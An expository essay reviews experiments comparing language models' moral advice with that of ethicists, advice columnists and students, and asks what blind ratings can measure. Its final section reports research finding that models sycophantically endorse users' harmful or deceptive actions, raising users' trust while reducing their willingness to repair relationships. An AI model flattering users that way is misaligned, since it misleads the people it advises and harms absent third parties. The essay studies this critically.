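# Language models rated against human ethicists on moral advice, and what such ratings can measure

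## The comparison of models with ethicists and the question it raises

Since 2023, several research teams have asked people to compare moral advice from language models with moral advice from humans. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that writes answers by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. It bases these predictions on large amounts of training text, including centuries of writing about right and wrong. Readers who did not know which advice came from the model often preferred the model's, though by small margins. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah wrote the human advice in two of the experiments. People disagree about what this preference shows.

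### A letter about a trust fund

One of the letters in these experiments came from a 44-year-old man who had been married for ten years. A trust fund pays him $25,000 a month, and his spouse does not know about it. When they met, he said he worked as a consultant, and his spouse, a doctor with long hours, never questioned this. He has repeatedly told his spouse that his income is secure and the doctor doesn't need to work, but the doctor loves the job and has kept it. His family has always advised him to say nothing about the money. The secret has become a burden, and he asks whether he should reveal it.

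He sent his question to The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column in which Appiah answers readers' moral problems. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, used this letter and 19 others that the column printed between May and August 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered each letter. Readers then saw Appiah's replies and GPT-4's and rated how useful the advice was.

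GPT-4's reply to the man with the trust fund runs to four paragraphs. The first describes trust as the foundation of a resilient relationship and warns that one hidden fact makes a partner wonder what else is hidden. The second sympathizes with him, since he may have wanted to be loved for himself and not for his money. The third criticizes him because marriage is a legal partnership, and his silence has denied the doctor the chance to make informed decisions about their shared life, including how hard to work. The last encourages him to tell the doctor and reassures him that the doctor's love grew without any knowledge of the money.

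The reply reads smoothly and takes the side most people would probably expect, but a careful reader could find two faults by checking it against the letter. It never mentions the consultancy, although the man invented that job and so did more than withhold information. It also suggests that the doctor might have worked less with a safety net in view, although the letter describes years of assurances that there was one. The letter does not, however, contain the answer to the man's question. It also does not help a reader decide whether advice that consoles him is better or worse than advice that makes him face the lie, which the reader has to settle before preferring one reply to another.

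One reply could be better than another because it is clearer, kinder or easier to act on, because it recommends the right course, or because it gives sounder reasons for the same course. Terwiesch and Meincke chose to measure perceived usefulness. They reasoned that most ethical dilemmas have no unique and optimal solution, so advice should be judged by how useful it seems to the person facing the dilemma. They could not ask the people who wrote to the column, because the letters are anonymous. Instead, they asked raters to imagine being in the letter writer's position, or to say which reply would serve the writer better.

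That choice is workable but narrow. The doctor also has a stake in whether the man tells, perhaps a larger one than his, and raters scoring usefulness to the man will consider the doctor's interests only if they happen to think of them. The argument from "no unique solution" also supports less than it may seem to, because a dilemma can have several acceptable answers and still have many bad ones. Advice to forge payslips from the consultancy would be bad even if the man found it extremely useful. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledged part of this, writing that they treated usefulness as a single quality though it probably has components, such as being actionable and being compassionate, that their raters may have weighed differently.

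### Rating without knowing the author

A rating is blind when the rater does not know whether a human or a model wrote the text. Terwiesch and Meincke either showed a rater one reply to score from 1 to 7, or showed both replies and asked the rater to choose between them. They did not tell raters where the replies came from or that a machine might have written any of them.

They also matched the style of the replies, because raters might otherwise have told them apart even without names. They told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist with a very specific way of writing, in the first person and usually in three or four paragraphs, and gave it one of Appiah's real replies to imitate. They revised these instructions until the length and layout matched. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. The version of GPT-4 they used was trained on text up to September 2021, so it could not have repeated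 the 2023 columns. The replies were fairly hard to tell apart. Some of the students and experts among the raters wrote in to say that they suspected a machine had written some of the replies, but that they could not tell which.

*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018) traces the case for hiding from judges whether a human or a machine wrote an answer to a 1947 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing complained that people forgive a human mathematician's blunders, while a machine that blunders "would probably be allowed no mercy", and he asked for "fair play". Estrada reads the later Turing test as a way to filter out the judge's prejudice, so that human and machine face the same standard. A blind rating does this for moral advice, but each rater still applies their own standard, and the experimenter normally can't know whether it is any good.

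### The Moral Turing Test

In Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation to moral questions. It appealed because it promised a way around disagreement about ethical standards. Some philosophers hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and others that certain duties bind whatever the consequences. They are unlikely to agree soon, but engineers could use a Turing-style test without settling the dispute, because the machine only has to be indistinguishable from a person.

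Allen and his co-authors recognized that conversation might be the wrong thing to judge, and sketched a variant in which the judge reads descriptions of what the human and the machine did, with all identifying details removed. This variant revealed a flaw that also affects the conversational test. If the machine behaved better than people do, for example by never losing patience or distorting the truth to avoid embarrassment, a judge would soon learn to identify it, and it would fail the test for behaving too well.

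In the comparative Moral Turing Test, the judge says whether the human or the machine is less moral than the other, instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if the judge does not rate it below the human. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, add a practical reason for preferring this version. A machine that merely passes for human may be as fallible as humans, and for safety's sake people may reasonably want more than that from a robot.

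In the original test, the judge's answer is either right or wrong, and the experimenter can mark it because they know which party is the machine. The repaired test asks the judge who is more moral, and there is no list of correct answers to that question. Each judge must apply some standard of their own, which brings back the disagreement about ethical standards that the test was meant to avoid. The result also depends on which human the machine is compared with. Being rated no worse than a careless human is a small achievement, and the experiments have used very different humans.

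In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran modified forms of both tests and knew of no earlier systematic attempt. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why some act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked the best answers. GPT-4 answered the same prompts with a length limit and no instruction to pose as a human. One pair of answers concerns an armed robbery in which a man who wants money for drugs follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. Both answers conclude that the robbery was wrong. The student's focuses on the harm to an innocent man and the robber's bad intentions, while GPT-4's focuses on the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and on a cycle of addiction.

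American adults read ten such pairs side by side and answered questions about each, including which response they agreed with more and which responder was more morally virtuous. They could also state no preference. The researchers revealed only afterwards that a computer had written one answer in every pair, and then asked participants to identify it. This order matters because people who know that a machine is involved may rate its answers lower or higher for that reason alone. Before the reveal, the researchers also asked participants to guess what sort of people had written the passages, to find out whether anyone suspected a computer unprompted. GPT-4 did well in the comparison, yet participants identified its answers more often than chance. Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about this combination, but Aharoni and colleagues say that GPT-4's seeming superiority is only one possible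 explanation for why participants could identify it.

The robbery case shows that a comparative judgment may rest on little evidence. The verdicts are the same, and hardly anyone would dispute them, so the participants had to judge which author was more virtuous from a few sentences of explanation.

### Moral talk and moral action

The best-known attack on the Moral Turing Test came from Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz in 2016. They argued, among other things, that talking about morality is not the same as acting morally. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, illustrate the point with a person who correctly says that it is good of Mr. X to help Mr. Y but never helps anybody. The test examines the ability to call acts right or wrong, which is different from the ability to do right. They think the variant that uses descriptions of actions has the same problem,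 because the judge still reads about conduct and never observes it.

Arnold and Scheutz go further. Estrada reports that they find even a test covering the whole range of moral behaviour inadequate, because the premise of imitation "sets up an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal". A system can imitate good conduct by deception, or reach acceptable answers by poor reasoning. Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification, which means designing systems whose reasoning people can inspect and hold to account before relying on what the systems do.

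The gap between talk and action matters less for advisers than for robots, since an adviser's whole job is to talk. A liar could tell the man with the trust fund to confess, and the advice would be no worse for it. The point about reasoning applies more strongly. Twenty good replies are evidence about the twenty-first only if whatever produced them will still work when the next letter is unlike the others, and a reader who sees only the replies has little basis for judging whether it will.

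Gerdes and Øhrstrøm set out the obvious reply that nobody can inspect a human being's motives either. People call a neighbour generous because of what the neighbour does, and behaviour is all anyone can use to judge humans or robots. They contrast this view with those of Aristotle, who distinguished being good from merely acting good, and Kant, who held that the reasons behind an act matter. They grant that inner states may matter, but for engineering purposes they favour measuring behaviour because only behaviour can be tested.

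Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test more directly, as "a good sufficiency test" for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. If the test is sufficient, passing it establishes that a machine acts morally, but failing it establishes nothing. A machine that gives itself away by being too good is therefore not a problem for Bohn's defence, because failing the test does not count against the machine. Bohn does have to answer Arnold and Scheutz, who deny that passing is enough. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot published a reply to Bohn the same year, and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

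Estrada takes a position between the two camps. Passing the test may not make a machine a moral agent, but the test may still help check whether the machine's behaviour conforms to human values, which is what researchers mean by "alignment". A mindless automaton can be dangerous if its behaviour departs far enough from what people want, so the behaviour is worth testing whatever one thinks about the mind. The distinction matters for blind ratings. People's approval is at least the right kind of evidence that advice fits what they already value, but it is evidence that the advice is correct only to the extent that they can recognise correct advice.

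### What a rating could be checked against

A thermometer in water boiling at sea level should read 100 degrees Celsius. If it reads 93, it is faulty, and someone who can see the water boiling can tell this without knowing how thermometers work. Other machines can also be checked by their results. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) points out that a good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner leaves floors clean with little supervision. But moral behaviour, according to the paper, has no clear task specification, and people disagree considerably about what that specification should be.

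It is hard to name anything that a rating of moral advice could be checked against, the way a thermometer can be checked against boiling water. A bad outcome would not prove the advice wrong. If the man tells his spouse about the money and the marriage ends, he may still have owed her the truth. The man's own verdict would be another rating, from someone with an interest in the matter. A panel of ethicists would supply more ratings, and their skill at moral questions would itself need checking.

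Some people expect more capable machines to know more about morality. High ratings for models' advice are early evidence for this only if they measure more than readers' approval, because approval would rise whether the models were learning what is right or learning what readers like to hear.

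## Perceived moral expertise in the rating experiments

Perceived moral expertise is how good an adviser seems at moral questions to the people who rate its advice. Since 2023, several teams have tried to measure it by having people judge a language model's moral writing against a human's. The human writers range from undergraduates to the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, so a win for the model means more in some experiments than in others. The size of the win also depends on how the researchers ask the question. People who have to pick one of two replies will reveal even a slight preference, which can disappear when they score each reply from 1 to 7 instead.

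### Students and ordinary Americans

The students in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues were not ethicists, but the researchers gave them an advantage over GPT-4 by using only the best of the 68 students' answers on each of ten acts. The raters who picked these answers looked for at least 150 characters, at least one moral reason, a position they could agree with and good quality overall. GPT-4 got one attempt at each act, and the researchers used its answers with only light editing.

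The 286 people in the final analysis came from a sample that matched US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. For each pair of answers, they said which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy, rational, compassionate, emotional and biased, which seemed the better person, and which answer they agreed with more. The researchers scored a preference for GPT-4 as −1, a preference for the student as +1 and no preference as 0. For each question, they added up a person's scores across the ten pairs, giving a total between −10 and +10, then averaged the ten totals into one overall score. The median overall score was −1.40, on GPT-4's side of the scale.

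That is a small lead, equal to a net preference for GPT-4 in fewer than two of the ten pairs. A participant who preferred GPT-4's answer in four pairs and the student's in three, with no preference in the other three, would score −1. Preferring GPT-4's answer in one more of the undecided pairs would make the score −2. The median lies between these two scores.

Aharoni and colleagues nevertheless call the effect large, because a standard measure of effect size, r, was 0.64. The two descriptions are compatible because r, in this kind of test, reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4 and depends little on how strongly each of them did. If every participant had favoured GPT-4 by just one passage in ten, r would be close to its maximum.

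The lead was also uneven across the ten questions, and it was larger for intellectual qualities than for moral ones. It was widest on intelligence, where the mean score was −2.96, followed by rationality (−2.40) and agreement (−2.10). On virtue, fairness and being the better person, the lead was only a little over one passage in ten. There was no lead on compassion, and the differences on bias and emotion were too small to be reliable.

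Five of the ten acts were moral wrongs, such as shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4's lead was larger on the moral wrongs, so skill at etiquette can't fully explain it. Participants rated the passages without being told who had written them, and only seven named a non-human source when asked. But once participants knew that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the others. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to their style.

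The first of two experiments in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral explanations from GPT-3.5 with explanations from a representative sample of Americans. The Decoder's news account of the preprint, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, reports that 501 US adults rated the explanations. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small.

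A newer experiment with similar models found more mixed results. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no judgments and short justifications from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family. The 60 scenarios included practical choices with no moral stakes, moral dilemmas at a distance ("impersonal" dilemmas), and "personal" dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Another 153 people then said whether they agreed with each judgment and its justification. They agreed more with the humans in the non-moral scenarios and more with the models in the personal dilemmas, with no reliable difference in the impersonal ones.

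Only the later of the two models had a statistically reliable lead in personal dilemmas, and its verdicts may explain part of that lead. In these dilemmas, it endorsed sacrificing one person to save several less often than the human authors did. A reader who objects to pushing someone off a bridge would therefore agree with it more often, however well it argued. Aharoni's robbery case avoids this problem because both authors condemned the robbery, but nobody needs advice on such a case.

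### Professional advice columnists

Columnists are a tougher comparison because they give advice for a living. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took five questions at random from each of ten columns. These included The Ethicist, Dear Abby, Dear Prudence, Miss Manners and Ask a Manager, so the questions covered etiquette and office life as well as ethics. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, answered each question with no instruction about tone or length, and the researchers removed phrases such as "I am a chatbot" from its answers.

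The researchers recruited 404 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one question with an answer from ChatGPT and one from a columnist, without being told which was which, and said which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better. Participants favored ChatGPT on all five measures. However, its answers averaged 281 words, compared with 142 for the columnists', and the extra length might have made them seem more complete or caring.

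Howe and colleagues therefore ran the survey again with 401 people and told ChatGPT to keep each answer within the length of the columnist's. The averages came out almost identical, at 143 and 142 words, and ChatGPT still won on every question. The paper shows the winning shares only in a chart, but they can be worked out roughly from its test statistics. In the second survey about 73% of participants must have called ChatGPT's answer the better one, and about 69% the more empathetic. (The same arithmetic, applied to a question whose result the paper does print, gives the right answer.)

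This is the widest margin in any of the comparisons with professionals, but the experiments differ in more than the human adviser, so it doesn't show that columnists are easier to beat than Appiah. Howe and colleagues let ChatGPT write in its own style, while the Wharton team had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's, which may have made its advice less appealing. Some of the questions also dated from as early as 2019, so ChatGPT's training data may have contained the columnists' answers.

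Howe's participants could not tell which answer came from the computer. In the first survey 54% guessed correctly and in the second 49%, when chance would give 50%. Aharoni's participants did much better, possibly because they each compared ten pairs instead of one and could notice habits that ran through all of one author's answers.

### Appiah's column

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) is the final version of the Wharton study that used the letter about the trust fund. The ratings date from September and October 2023. The raters were 100 paid lay people recruited through the website Prolific, 69 Wharton MBA students, and a panel of scholars and clergy. The panel's 18 members were 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and each received $250 or a donation to charity. Seventeen of them responded.

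Raters who scored one reply at a time gave both GPT-4's and Appiah's replies an average of about 5 out of 7 for usefulness. After allowing for differences between raters and between letters, Meincke and colleagues estimated GPT-4's advantage at 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. An advantage of more than about a quarter of a point for Appiah, or half a point for GPT-4, is therefore unlikely. This is good evidence that the two were close in perceived usefulness, at least for the three groups combined.

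When raters had to choose between the two replies, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time across the three groups. The last column of the table gives the range of true preferences consistent with each group's choices, converted from the paper's confidence intervals.

| Raters | Choices | Chose GPT-4 | Plausible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 517 | 59.6% | 53% to 68% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
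| Scholars and clergy | 110 | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |

Only the lay raters showed a statistically significant preference. They chose GPT-4's reply more often than Appiah's, although the Terwiesch and Meincke working paper gives nearly equal average scores from these raters, 5.06 for GPT-4 and 5.05 for Appiah. The two results are compatible because a share of choices counts how often one reply wins, not by how much. If GPT-4's reply is slightly more useful for six letters out of ten and Appiah's is clearly more useful for the other four, GPT-4 wins 60% of the choices, but the average scores can be equal.

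The paper expresses the scholars' and clergy's preference as odds of 1.23, meaning that they chose GPT-4's reply about 1.23 times for each time they chose Appiah's, a share of 55% (1.23/2.23). The confidence interval for the odds is wide, running from 0.51 to 3.00, which corresponds to shares of 34% to 75%. Experts like these might therefore prefer Appiah two to one or GPT-4 three to one. The interval is so wide because the 110 choices came from only 11 people. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 110 choices by different people would.

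The data from the experts alone don't support the claim by Meincke and colleagues to have established that experts judge the model's advice "equally valuable". Finding no difference among 11 people doesn't show that there is none, and only six experts gave scores from 1 to 7. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the expert group is "probably the gold standard". If so, the experiment's evidence is weakest for the group whose judgment matters most. Terwiesch and Meincke also recruited the panel mainly through their personal networks, and they admitted that its make-up was somewhat arbitrary.

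The lay result has a different weakness. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that crowd workers who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer to which Appiah had given "long and earnest thought". The timings partly support his objection. Lay raters who chose between replies took a median of 29 minutes for ten letters and a short questionnaire. That leaves less than three minutes for each letter and two replies of more than 300 words, enough to read everything about once. The raters had little time to work out whether a reply had missed something, such as the invented consultancy in the letter about the trust fund, although they weren't clicking at random. The experts took 39 minutes, which is not much longer.

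Dillion and colleagues also used Appiah as the human expert in their second experiment, but with a later model, GPT-4o, and more letters and raters. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of these columns, so it may have included Appiah's answers.

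Asking raters whether advice is correct comes closer to measuring moral expertise than asking whether it is useful, but their answers are still opinions. When 900 people rate a reply as highly correct, their ratings show only that it seems correct to them.

The change in the paper's title reflects this limit. The preprint was called *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. In the published title, "outperforms" became "rivals" and "providing moral guidance" became "perceived moral expertise", which shifted the claim from the quality of the guidance to the impression it leaves. The preprint also stated that "LLMs have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", a line Scientific American quoted. Ratings alone cannot support that statement, but they can support the published abstract's more careful conclusion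 that people may increasingly view models as sources of moral expertise.

### Preferring the advice but not the adviser

Many people who like a model's advice would still rather ask a human. At the end of each survey, Howe and colleagues asked participants to imagine having a social dilemma and to say who should answer it. In the first survey 77% wanted a human, and in the second 85% did. Since about 73% of the second group had preferred ChatGPT's answer, more than half of that group must have preferred both ChatGPT's answer and a human adviser. Aharoni's participants were similarly reluctant to consult an AI for moral advice, rating their willingness at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

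Howe's participants knew by then that a computer had written one of the two answers, but not which one. Howe and colleagues suggested that people might have been more willing to consult ChatGPT if they had learned that it wrote the answer they liked. The second study by Meincke and colleagues comes close to testing this. In 2025, they collected ratings of the same 20 letters from a new group of 642 lay raters, each of whom saw five letters under one of three conditions.

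One group saw only the letters and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They favoured the human in 72.6% of cases. Another group read both replies, each labelled with its true source, and chose Appiah's in 53.2% of cases. The last group read the same replies without labels and chose Appiah's in 46.3% of cases.

Meincke and colleagues interpret the fall from 72.6% to 53.2% as a sign that aversion to AI advice weakens once people see how good it is. That may be right, but the wording of the question also changed, which they acknowledge may account for some of the fall. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second said which of two texts was more useful. A person can sensibly want a human adviser and still find a particular AI-written text more useful, as most of Howe's participants apparently did.

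The comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies is cleaner, because the texts and the question were the same. Showing the source moved about seven choices in a hundred from GPT-4 to Appiah. It also affected the usefulness scores: with labels, raters scored Appiah's replies 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale, but without labels the difference was not statistically significant. Even with labels, raters still chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time.

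The unlabelled condition also repeats the first study's comparison among lay raters, with about twice as many choices. Raters chose GPT-4 over Appiah 53.7% of the time, down from 59.6% in the first study. Because the larger sample gives the smaller lead, quoting only the 59.6% overstates how much the public prefers GPT-4.

Contrary to the average result, for four of the 20 letters, people who had read the AI's advice were less inclined to choose the AI than people who had read only the letter. One of these letters was about moving beach gear that its owners had left unattended to hold a spot, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these letters were less emotional than others, such as those about infidelity, and that Appiah had told the writers plainly what to do while GPT-4 stayed abstract. They looked for this pattern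 only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in another experiment. It is plausible, though, that clear instructions matter more when the writer wants a decision than when the writer mainly wants sympathy.

In two other experiments, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice from a language model about everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. They told some participants that the advice came from a language model and others that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the human adviser as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their moral judgments just as much under either label. People who say they distrust AI advice may therefore be less protected against bad advice than they appear to be.

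Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with a judgment when they believed an AI had made it, regardless of who actually had. This resembles the effect of Meincke's labels, but it is weaker evidence that the belief lowers agreement, because participants formed the belief themselves and may have attributed a judgment to an AI because they disliked it. Meincke's and Landes's teams decided who saw which label, so differences between their groups can be attributed to the label with more confidence.

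Based on their results, Meincke and colleagues also suggest that organisations might let people read the arguments in AI advice before learning its source, so that prejudice does not get in the way. They urge caution, because withholding the source could be manipulative. Withholding it also assumes that people judge the advice better without knowing where it came from. That is reasonable if the source only triggers prejudice, but some readers may consider it relevant, for instance because they want an adviser who can be held accountable for the advice.

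### One ethicist and ageing models

Both main comparisons with an ethicist use Appiah. The margins of error in Meincke's statistical model account for variation among raters and letters, but not among ethicists, because that variation can't be estimated from one person. Adding more raters or letters wouldn't solve this problem, and another philosopher might have been rated well above GPT-4 or well below it.

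A column is also an unusual sample of an ethicist's abilities, because Appiah has to answer a short letter in a few paragraphs, for strangers as well as the letter writer. In conversation, an ethicist could ask the man with the trust fund what his spouse believes about the consultancy and whether they have ever argued about money. Terwiesch and Meincke accepted this limit and wrote that they were testing Appiah's newspaper writing, not his ability to advise.

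Appiah did not dispute the result when he corresponded with the researchers. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah attributed it to the model's persuasiveness and to the model having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. If that explanation is right, a columnist who takes an unusual position for good reasons would be at a disadvantage in any such contest.

The models are also older than the publication dates suggest. The paper by Meincke and colleagues appeared in March 2026, but its GPT-4 replies came from a version unchanged since March 2023. Garcia and colleagues published in August 2026 using models from 2022. The most recent model in any of the comparisons with Appiah is GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models might well win by a larger margin because they reason better, but they might not if the ratings mostly reward a fluent and agreeable manner that GPT-4 already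 had.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the ethicist comparison using a 2026 model. Meincke and his co-authors have said they are curious whether the results would change. The closest study is probably *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), which compares humans with three newer models on the different task of finding a third option in a two-sided dilemma. Human-written compromises won 29% of their pairings overall, and human attempts to reframe the dilemma won 24%, where 50% would be even. The humans came closest to even on the feasibility of reframed options, with 43%.

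Other researchers have replaced human judges with language models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared how well philosophers and models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should contain, and used another language model to do the scoring. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, had earlier worked with Daniel Kilov and others on an experiment in which blinded human judges chose between answers. Lazar explains in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that he changed methods because human judges are too slow and expensive for a test with a thousand cases, and because their preferences "are often swayed by irrelevant factors, such as response length and style".

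## Preference and what raters respond to

Lazar's complaint about human judges concerns construct validity, or how well a measure captures what its users want to measure. An essay mark has poor construct validity if copying out the same essay in neater handwriting raises it. The mark may still predict which students will do well, since careful students may also write neatly, but it partly measures handwriting. A high score for moral advice may likewise partly reflect length, polish or flattery.

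The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They were concerned with qualities, such as personality traits, for which psychologists have no accepted measure. A researcher who can't compare a score with the right answer can still work out which other scores it should rise and fall with, which groups should differ on it, and which changes should affect it if the test measures the intended quality. If the results don't match these predictions, either the test or the researcher's theory of the quality is faulty.

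This approach suits moral advice because it doesn't need an answer key. A rating of moral quality should stay roughly the same when only a reply's style, length or flattery changes. It should fall when the reply becomes morally worse, for instance when someone edits it to recommend forging payslips. Both tests are needed because raters who gave every reply a 5 would pass the first.

Consistent ratings can't replace either test. Aharoni's participants answered ten questions about each pair of authors, and their answers tended to be consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. Aharoni and colleagues used this result to justify averaging the ten answers into one quality score. But the answers would also be consistent if participants formed a good general impression of one author and let it influence all their ratings,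 which psychologists call a halo effect. A halo effect can't fully explain the ratings, since GPT-4 had a clear lead on intelligence and none on compassion. Still, a longer answer in more formal words would suggest intelligence more readily than the other qualities.

### Length and wording

GPT-4's first answers in that experiment were much longer than the students'. Aharoni and colleagues told it to answer as directly as possible, in at most 600 characters, but its answers were still a quarter longer on average. They accepted this gap to avoid pushing GPT-4 too far from its natural way of writing. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers. Careless typing by the students therefore can't explain much of the result, but length and vocabulary might.

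When participants later learned that a computer had written half the passages, 70% listed word choice among the differences they had noticed, and 70% listed length. These answers show that the differences were visible, but not that they raised GPT-4's ratings, because participants were explaining after the fact how the computer's writing differed from the students'.

Warren, Nichols and colleagues argue in their November 2025 reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, that the differences did raise the ratings. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise the reply as finding that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features can predispose people to see a machine as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of wording that affect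 how readers process a text. Aharoni and his co-author Eddy Nahmias answered the reply in the same journal.

The armed robbery example shows why the original passages can't easily settle this dispute. GPT-4's appeal to the victim's rights is more formal than the student's appeal to harm, but it is also a different reason. A participant who preferred GPT-4's answer could have been responding to the formality or to the reason. Aharoni and colleagues did not write pairs that gave the same reason in two styles, so even if an analysis of their ten pairs shows that style and preference go together, it will be hard to tell whether style produced the preference.

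The effect of length is easier to assess, because Howe's team and the Wharton team matched the lengths and lay raters still leaned towards the model. Extra length may have helped GPT-4 against the students, but raters can prefer a model without it.

The Wharton result is weaker evidence about style. Meincke and colleagues write that imitating Appiah gave them a clear comparison "focusing on quality alone". That is an overstatement, because two replies can match in length and paragraphing and still differ in warmth, concreteness or how quickly they reassure the reader.

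The researchers could have had GPT-4 answer the same 20 letters again in its own style to find out how much, if at all, the imitation lowered its ratings.

The best evidence against a simple stylistic explanation comes from Garcia and colleagues, who examined which features of a justification predicted readers' reactions. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns predicted whether readers thought a human or a machine had written it, but were not themselves associated with agreement. Garcia and colleagues conclude that such features affect agreement mainly through readers' guesses about the source. Readers did tend to disagree with justifications that used cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save", but these words reflect the argument more than the style, since a writer who counts lives is usually arguing for the sacrifice.

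This evidence is limited because half of Garcia's agreement score came from whether readers accepted a yes-or-no verdict, which they can do however well or badly the author writes. Style can influence ratings more when readers are asked which of two authors seems more virtuous.

Terwiesch told Penn Today that he agrees with Appiah's explanation of the Wharton result, and added that models have become "really capable of finding our sweet spots". He therefore does not treat the result purely as a measure of ethical quality.

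### The adviser's name and manner

Keeping the advice identical is the clearest way to test whether something else affects its rating. In one study in *Me vs. the machine?*, all participants read advice that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from another online worker. Those who believed ChatGPT had written it rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and recommended relying on it less.

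The text was identical, so its quality can't explain the difference. Participants may still have been reasonable, because the source of advice can be a clue to its quality. It makes sense for a patient who can't assess a prescription to ask whether a doctor wrote it. But ratings influenced by the source measure the adviser's reputation as well as the advice, which is a good reason to hide the source from raters when the aim is to evaluate the advice.

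Blind raters can still guess whether a judgment came from a person or a machine. Garcia's participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct guess, identified the source 64% of the time for the earlier of the two models and 71% for the later one. They tended to agree less with judgments they thought came from a machine. In personal dilemmas, this bias was strong with the earlier model and undetectable with the later one. The bias can't explain why models win blind comparisons, because it works against them. If some raters suspected a machine, the model's lead would probably have been larger without their suspicion.

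A label can also affect opinions of the adviser and of the advice differently. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports this result for recommendations on both societal and personal problems. Perceived moral expertise is a judgment about the adviser, so the same readers may respond differently to "how competent is the author?" and "how good is this advice?"

Raters may respond to an adviser's manner as well as its name. Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults and imagine consulting a chatbot about them. People who found language models more likeable also rated them as more capable of moral judgment, but were no more likely to see them as acting on their own initiative. The same was true of people who found the models more intelligent.

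These are only correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and the respondents imagined the advice. As Liew and colleagues acknowledge, someone keen on chatbots may rate them highly on everything. The survey makes it plausible that a friendly tone raises a model's moral reputation. To establish this, researchers would have to give people the same advice in friendly and cold versions.

### Advice that takes the reader's side

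Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its users and approve of what they do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in personal conflicts, where agreeing with the user usually means siding against someone who is absent. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or otherwise harming someone.

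Cheng and colleagues then tested how such approval affects people. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

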